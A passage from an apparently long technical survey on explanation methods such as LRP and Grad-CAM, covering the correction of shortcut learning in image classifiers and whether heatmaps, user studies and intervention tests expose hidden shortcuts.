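With only two validation images in a rare group, the group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and classifying one of those images differently changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. This is a serious problem for ClArC because it has many settings to choose, including the layer, the type of direction and, for RR-ClArC, the strength of the penalty.

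If a corrected model is right about half the time on rare cases, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four rare validation images in a symmetric dataset right. Someone who tries 100 settings that produce such models can expect about six to look perfect on the rare groups by luck.

Delzer and Bender's results show how much model selection can affect accuracy. For the follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score had a test accuracy of 76.6 per cent, but changing only the type of direction would have given 81.1 per cent. With SpRAy labels on the symmetric Smiling data, the selected RR-ClArC model reached 57.0 per cent, while the model ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. In that case the correction had worked, but mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice of model.

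On the symmetric Squares data, RR-ClArC's accuracy was 86.8 per cent with SpRAy's labels and 79.6 per cent with the true labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. If chance in choosing settings can cause a difference of seven points, smaller differences in the tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another, especially since each dataset had only one starting network.

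CFKD uses another criterion, the share of new counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the right feature changed. This needs no group labels, but it is only as reliable as the teacher.

### When the heatmap improves but the evidence does not

Researchers often judge a correction by whether the heatmaps have moved to the right place. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that this confuses localisation, which means that the heatmap falls on the expected region, with faithfulness, which means that the highlighted region affects the model's output.

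The study used Grad-CAM instead of LRP on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. One network was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with an additional term to encourage consistency, meaning that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its heatmap in the same way. Neither network received the tumour outlines, which were used only to evaluate the heatmaps.

| | Ordinary | With consistency term | Better |
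|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Higher |
| Strongest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of the heatmap in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. Insertion restores the most highlighted pixels first, as in the test of Li and colleagues, and tracks the model's probability for the class. Deletion alters the most highlighted pixels first, and the probability should fall quickly if the heatmap is faithful. The heatmaps became better placed, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

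This supports the warning but does not prove that faithfulness stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the variation across the five patient splits, and Akter and colleagues used a single random seed. The tests also compare two different networks, which may respond differently to altered pixels regardless of their heatmaps.

Earlier research had shown that one can use parts of the scan outside the tumour to predict the tumour type in the collection they used. A network's heatmap could therefore highlight the tumour even if much of the network's accuracy came from other parts of the scan.

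The argument applies even more strongly to ISNet, because its training directly rewards low relevance in the background. Low background relevance in its heatmaps therefore shows only that the training reached its goal. The evidence that the model improved comes from its F1 scores on images with misleading shapes and on X-rays from other sources.

### Shortcuts that disappear only from the heatmap

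Training a network with a penalty on its heatmaps may change the heatmaps without removing the shortcut. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes whatever change lowers the penalty. Anders and colleagues cite research in which people altered networks to produce almost arbitrary heatmaps without changing the predictions. They conclude that such penalties are not guaranteed to work in general.

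If a penalty covers the heatmap for only one class, a model can still use a shortcut through its score for another class. Suppose an X-ray classifier has inputs for the lung and a hospital mark, both equal to 1. Its "sick" score is the lung input, and its "healthy" score is twice the lung input minus three times the mark. With the mark, the scores are 1 for "sick" and −1 for "healthy". Without it, they are 1 and 2, so the mark changes the diagnosis from "healthy" to "sick". The mark has a relevance of −3 in the heatmap for "healthy" but zero in the heatmap for "sick". Bassi and colleagues penalise the heatmaps of all classes for this reason.

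Some explanation methods make it easier than others for a network to produce heatmaps with clean backgrounds while the background still affects its output. Bassi and colleagues warn that this can happen when the penalty is applied to Grad-CAM heatmaps, because Grad-CAM uses a late layer, where a feature in the middle of the picture may already contain information from the corner. On the dog photographs with planted shapes, a network trained with a Grad-CAM penalty scored 0.94 with the usual shapes and 0.10 with misleading ones.

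*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) argues that reducing the flow of LRP relevance to the background should also reduce the background's influence on the output, because relevance follows the influence of each neuron on the next.

Penalizing the relevance of a shortcut discourages a model from using it only as far as relevance tracks influence, which depends on the propagation rule. Under LRP-0, a watermark coded as zero gets no relevance, even if removing it would change the score. The penalty could still respond to the model's use of that region in images without the watermark, where the input is not zero, and ISNet's rule for pixels avoids this problem. In a transformer, however, a mark that affected the answer only by directing attention elsewhere would get no relevance in any image under the usual rules, so the penalty would not discourage the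 model from using it.

Delzer and Bender warn that after P-ClArC inserts its projection, the layers before it must stay fixed. If those layers continue to train, the network may encode the shortcut in a different direction, which the projection does not remove. Estimating the direction again after training would be a simple way to check for this.

An intervention test can reveal a hidden shortcut without relying on any heatmap. In one such test, ISNet's scores stayed the same whether the planted shapes were present, absent or misleading, so it had not merely learned to keep the shapes out of its heatmaps. Developers could test a real X-ray classifier by erasing the hospital's lettering from the images, or pasting in lettering from another hospital, and counting how many diagnoses change.

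## Whether explanations expose errors that nobody has pointed out

Erasing a hospital's lettering from X-rays is a good test, but only someone who suspects the lettering would think of it. In most demonstrations of LRP, the researchers planted the shortcut or knew of it from earlier work, so they didn't test the harder task of finding one that nobody suspects. The aeroplane padding is one exception, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had not been looking for it. But a list of discoveries leaves out every shortcut that people missed, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method works. To measure that, researchers plant errors in models and check whether the explanations would alert someone who had not been told about them.

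### Planted errors in data, labels and weights

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of error and computed heatmaps with 15 feature attribution methods. Two were versions of LRP: LRP-ε and a preset mixture of rules that spreads relevance evenly at the pixel layer.

| Error | How they planted it | Effect on the LRP heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
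| Shortcut | All birds against the sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Relevance on the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of the training labels flipped | Hardly any visible change |
| Lost weights | Random weights in the upper layers | Hardly any change with the mixture |
| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothes given to networks trained on something else | Often little visible change |

The network trained on the altered backgrounds used the shortcut, since it was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. Adebayo and colleagues scored the heatmaps by using the structural similarity index to compare them with an ideal heatmap that marks only the background. The index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LRP-ε scored 0.65 and the mixture 0.69, near the best result of 0.70.

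Both versions of LRP scored 0.85 against a second ideal heatmap. But that heatmap was partly built from each method's own heatmap of the empty background, so a method could score well just by producing similar heatmaps with and without the animal. One gradient method scored 0.98 against this heatmap and only 0.075 against the first. The scores also cover only the network that had learned the shortcut. A network that ignored the bamboo forest might still have produced some relevance there, because the forest is full of sharp edges.

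For the wrong labels, they compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods. This is not surprising, because a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" may still use the dog's head to recognise the picture, and the heatmap doesn't show that the label is wrong.

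The results for unfamiliar images are more worrying for anyone who judges heatmaps by eye. For pictures of clothes, the LRP-ε heatmaps from a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.77, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.01. Both probably showed the garment's outline, because these pictures have a black background and LRP-ε gives almost no relevance to black pixels. A heatmap can therefore look sensible even when the network was never trained on clothes.

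### A shortcut that the user does not suspect

In the background experiment, the researchers knew where the relevance should fall. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know this. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to a single class in each collection: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur that is hard to see.

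They verified each shortcut with an intervention test. For a signal added to class $j$, the spurious score is

$$P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}) .$$

A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The four feature attribution methods in this study were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass). The study did not include LRP. The table gives the lowest and highest similarity among the four methods for the hand X-rays.

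| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps of the relying network and the true location of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Heatmaps of the relying and normal networks, signal absent | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Heatmaps of the relying and normal networks, signal present | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Someone who checks the heatmap for an image with the tag will see the tag marked. The heatmap does not mark the blur, so even someone who knows about the blur will not find it from the heatmap.

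The middle row represents a user who sees only images without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no clear warning in this case. Their own scale makes this less certain, because it treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the heatmaps of the two networks did differ. However, Adebayo and colleagues give no figure for two normal networks with different random starting points, which might differ just as much. In any case, a user with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

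False alarms were also common. On the dog photographs, the heatmaps of normal networks matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag. With the plain gradient, the normal network's heatmaps matched more closely. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with LRP and a watermark.

Two other kinds of explanation also failed to expose an error that nobody had pointed out. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to concepts that the user supplies as sets of example images. It detected the tag when the user tested for a tag, but scores for medical concepts such as "wrist" did not reveal the problem. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. Users usually hope that the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. This happened more often in networks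 with a shortcut, so the defective networks looked better.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

### Whether people notice

People can fail to act on evidence of an error in a heatmap. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine that they were testing dog breed classifiers before sale. The participants saw photographs, the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, not from LRP.

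A normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods, and a model with a background shortcut received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants who rated the shortcut model noted that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. The model trained on wrong labels was rated lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because participants could see that its answers were wrong, which people who know dogs can do without a heatmap. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

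The 2022 study included a group that received no explanations. The study's 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, used the same scale. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
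|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the shortcut model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. But the SmoothGrad heatmaps may have helped a little, since participants who saw them gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. Still, a rating of 3 means indecision and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a model.

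Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested LRP itself in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on PASCAL VOC and asked 64 people to predict whether it would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples: six that the network had classified correctly, three in which it had missed the animal, and three in which it had detected an animal that was not there. Half the participants also saw LRP-αβ heatmaps (α = 2, β = 1) of the examples.

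Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's answers correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. That is about 8.5 photographs out of 14 instead of 7.7, and guessing at random would give 7. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The heatmaps led people to mention the highlighted features, but Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this drew attention away from properties that heatmaps rarely highlight. Predicting a network's answers also differs from finding a shortcut, because someone can recognise that a network relies on the rails under trains and still be unable to predict its answer for a blurry photograph.

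As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of whether people can use LRP heatmaps to find a shortcut they haven't been told about. Recent user studies have mostly measured other things. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the model. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people named the object that a heatmap highlighted. A model that relies on a shortcut could do well in both studies, because its heatmaps might still be clear and convincing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the methods, notes that tests with experts doing their real work remain rare.

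### CLEVR-XAI and the difference between objects and shortcuts

LRP has done well in tests with a known right answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured shapes on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on one object, so the relevance should fall there. The main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of relevance within the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. The table gives averages over the simple questions that the network answered correctly, which were 98.2 per cent of the 39,761.

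| Method | Mass accuracy, right object | Rank accuracy, right object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Most of the relevance was on the object in the question, even though all the shapes stand out from the grey surface. A heatmap driven by salience would have spread its relevance over all of them, so this is good evidence that LRP does more than mark whatever stands out.

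However, the figure of 0.85 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Arras and colleagues tried ten formulas for combining the three colour values of each pixel and reported the best result for each method. For mass accuracy, the best formulas squared the relevance, which gives more weight to the pixels with the highest relevance. If the correct object and the rest of the picture have the same number of pixels, and each pixel has a relevance of 3 in the object and 1 elsewhere, the object's share of the total is 75 per cent before squaring and 90 per cent after.

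They also chose the propagation rules by their scores on the benchmark. LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, combined with a special rule for the pixels, scored best, while using LRP-ε in every layer scored very poorly. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such benchmark for choosing between the rules.

More fundamentally, the test assumes that the network uses the right object. Li and colleagues describe this as a natural assumption for a well-trained network, but it fails when the network has learned a shortcut. If a network recognised horses only by a watermark, a faithful heatmap would get a mass accuracy of zero for the horse. The grey background in CLEVR-XAI contains no information by design, so it has no shortcut for LRP to find.

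Arras and colleagues point out that the question changes how their question-answering network processes the picture, whereas an image classifier detects the features of all its classes in much the same way and separates them only at the end. They say this is why a classifier's heatmaps for different classes may look alike. It is also a reason not to expect LRP to be as precise on a classifier.

### Recent tests of shortcut detection

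*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that most people inspect heatmaps one at a time, without a statistical test over the whole dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings across sets of three models. Averages over a dataset work best for a shortcut with a fixed position, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that they can hide shortcuts that move around or occur in only some images.

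For models that take both an image and a text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much of a prediction depends on each. A planted marker in images of digits raised the image's share from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent. A planted line of text naming the hospital raised the text's share from 41.2 to 72.9 per cent. The method flagged every prediction in the test that followed the image marker and 73.8 per cent of those that followed the text line, with no false alarms. The user does not need to know what the shortcut is, but does need to know how much the model usually relies on each input. This makes the method weaker if the shortcut is in most of the data, because relying on it is then the model's usual behaviour. The test was small, with at most 15 inputs in each group.

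In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that separates real product photographs from AI-generated ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, which showed that most of the classifier's apparent ability came from recognizing the file format.

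The study is not direct evidence about LRP, because none of the 18 heatmap methods in the final comparison was LRP. The researchers had to drop a nineteenth, a transformer method related to LRP, because it returned an empty heatmap for every image with their software. The study is more useful for how they found the shortcut, which was by converting files rather than reading heatmaps.

A heatmap can overlap with the expected region without showing what affects the classifier's score. One study used photographs in which AI had altered one area. A simple edge filter placed its strongest pixel inside that area 65 per cent of the time, more often than any method that returned a usable heatmap for every image. Yet blurring the regions that the filter highlighted did not lower the classifier's score clearly more than blurring random regions. For one of the researchers' own methods, blurring the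 highlighted regions did affect the score more than blurring random ones, although its heatmaps overlapped with the altered area less than a random heatmap did.

### Shortcuts that a heatmap cannot locate

File compression leaves traces all over an image, so there is no one place for a heatmap to mark. Brightness is a simpler example. Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of the $n$ pixels:

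$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_i = \frac{x_i}{n} .$$

If a network judges a photograph by its total brightness, the LRP heatmap is a copy of the photograph. When a white dog with a brightness of 0.9 covers a fifth of the picture and the rest is dark grass with a brightness of 0.1, the dog gets 69 per cent of the relevance, so the network appears to have learned to recognise dogs. Switching to LRP-γ or LRP-αβ doesn't help, because all the contributions are positive and both rules divide them in the same way. Darkening the whole photograph would immediately reveal that the network relies on brightness, but clustering the pixel heatmaps of many photographs with SpRAy would not. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that such clustering works only for biases that produce high relevance in similar places.

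A shortcut can also lie on the object itself. If all the malignant tissue in a collection comes from a laboratory whose stain is slightly redder, relevance on the tumour could mean that the network recognises the cells or that it recognises the stain. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP's mass accuracy was similar for questions about colour (0.87) and for all the simple questions, which also ask about shape, size and material (0.85). The heatmaps show which object the network used, but not whether it used the object's colour or its shape. Concept relevance propagation can sometimes narrow down which property the network used.

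Errors caused by a missing feature are even harder to expose. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of one such mistake could not show the reason, because the patch was not in the image.

The same thing happens in LRP's arithmetic. Let the score for "sheep" be

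$$f = \text{animal} + 3 \times \text{patch} - 2 .$$

A sheep with the patch scores 2, and a sheep without it scores −1. For the sheep without the patch, LRP-0 assigns 1 to the animal, 0 to the missing patch, and −2 to the bias term. The heatmap leaves out the bias term, so it shows the user only evidence for a sheep, even though the network classified the picture as not a sheep.

A heatmap sometimes highlights the place where a missing feature would be. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on pictures in which a white square in the corner marks automobiles. The network's accuracy is 98 per cent with the square and 63 per cent without it. On pictures without the square, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap is still in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient heatmap. The network evidently uses the corner even when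 the square is absent. But a user who sees an empty piece of road highlighted would have to guess that a white square is missing. The textbook cautions that such tools help "only if you know to check".

### Simpler checks and what they require

Several checks need no explanation method. They differ mainly in what the user has to know beforehand.

| Check | What the user needs | What it can miss |
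|---|---|---|
| Reading heatmaps | An idea of what the model should use, and images that contain the shortcut | Shortcuts that are spread out, on the object or absent |
| Accuracy by subgroup | A record of the suspected attribute for each test example | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| Accuracy on new data | Labelled examples from another source | Shortcuts that both sources share |
| Removing the suspected feature | The feature, and a realistic way to remove it | Everything that nobody suspects |
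| Removing what should matter | Knowledge of what the answer depends on | Shortcuts on the object itself |

Measuring accuracy by subgroup takes the least effort of these if the records exist, but each group needs enough examples. Suppose a model is right on 55 per cent of the X-rays whose hospital tag is missing or misleading. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 such images and about 30 with ten.

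For social bias, this check has an advantage over a heatmap because it doesn't require locating gender in a photograph. Anyone who has recorded the gender of the people in the test set can compare error rates by gender. This comparison doesn't establish whether the model uses gender, however. Error rates may differ because one group has fewer or worse photographs, and they may be equal even if the model does use gender.

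If nobody has recorded the attribute, the user has to discover the groups. Delzer and Bender write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for this, apart from labelling by hand. They also mention methods that first train a weaker model and use its mistakes as a substitute for the rare groups. Similarly, a person can look through a model's mistakes for what they have in common. This doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut beforehand, but it works only if the test set contains examples on which the shortcut fails.

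New data can reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, as it did in the AI-image study after an apparent fix. Kuturin and colleagues had converted all the generated images to WebP and retrained their classifier, which then scored 0.9976 on converted test images. But it caught only 24.7 per cent of generated images in their original format, because it had learned to recognise traces of the conversion. Applying the same final conversion to both classes of image fixed much of the problem. Ensuring that no product appeared in both the training and test sets had not helped, because the file formats differed in the same way in each set.

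A fall in accuracy on new data is not enough to identify what caused it. The new images may be harder, or the disease may look different in another group of patients. Heatmaps can suggest possible causes, which intervention tests can then check.

Removing the protein, which should matter, exposed the flaw in the drug discovery models, because they still predicted binding almost as well. Similarly, the network trained on birds and dogs was 97 per cent accurate on backgrounds alone. To run this check, the user only needs to know that the answer should depend on the animal, and doesn't have to suspect sky or bamboo. But if the network had relied on the birds being brighter than the dogs, the check would have missed the error, because removing the animals would have removed the shortcut too.
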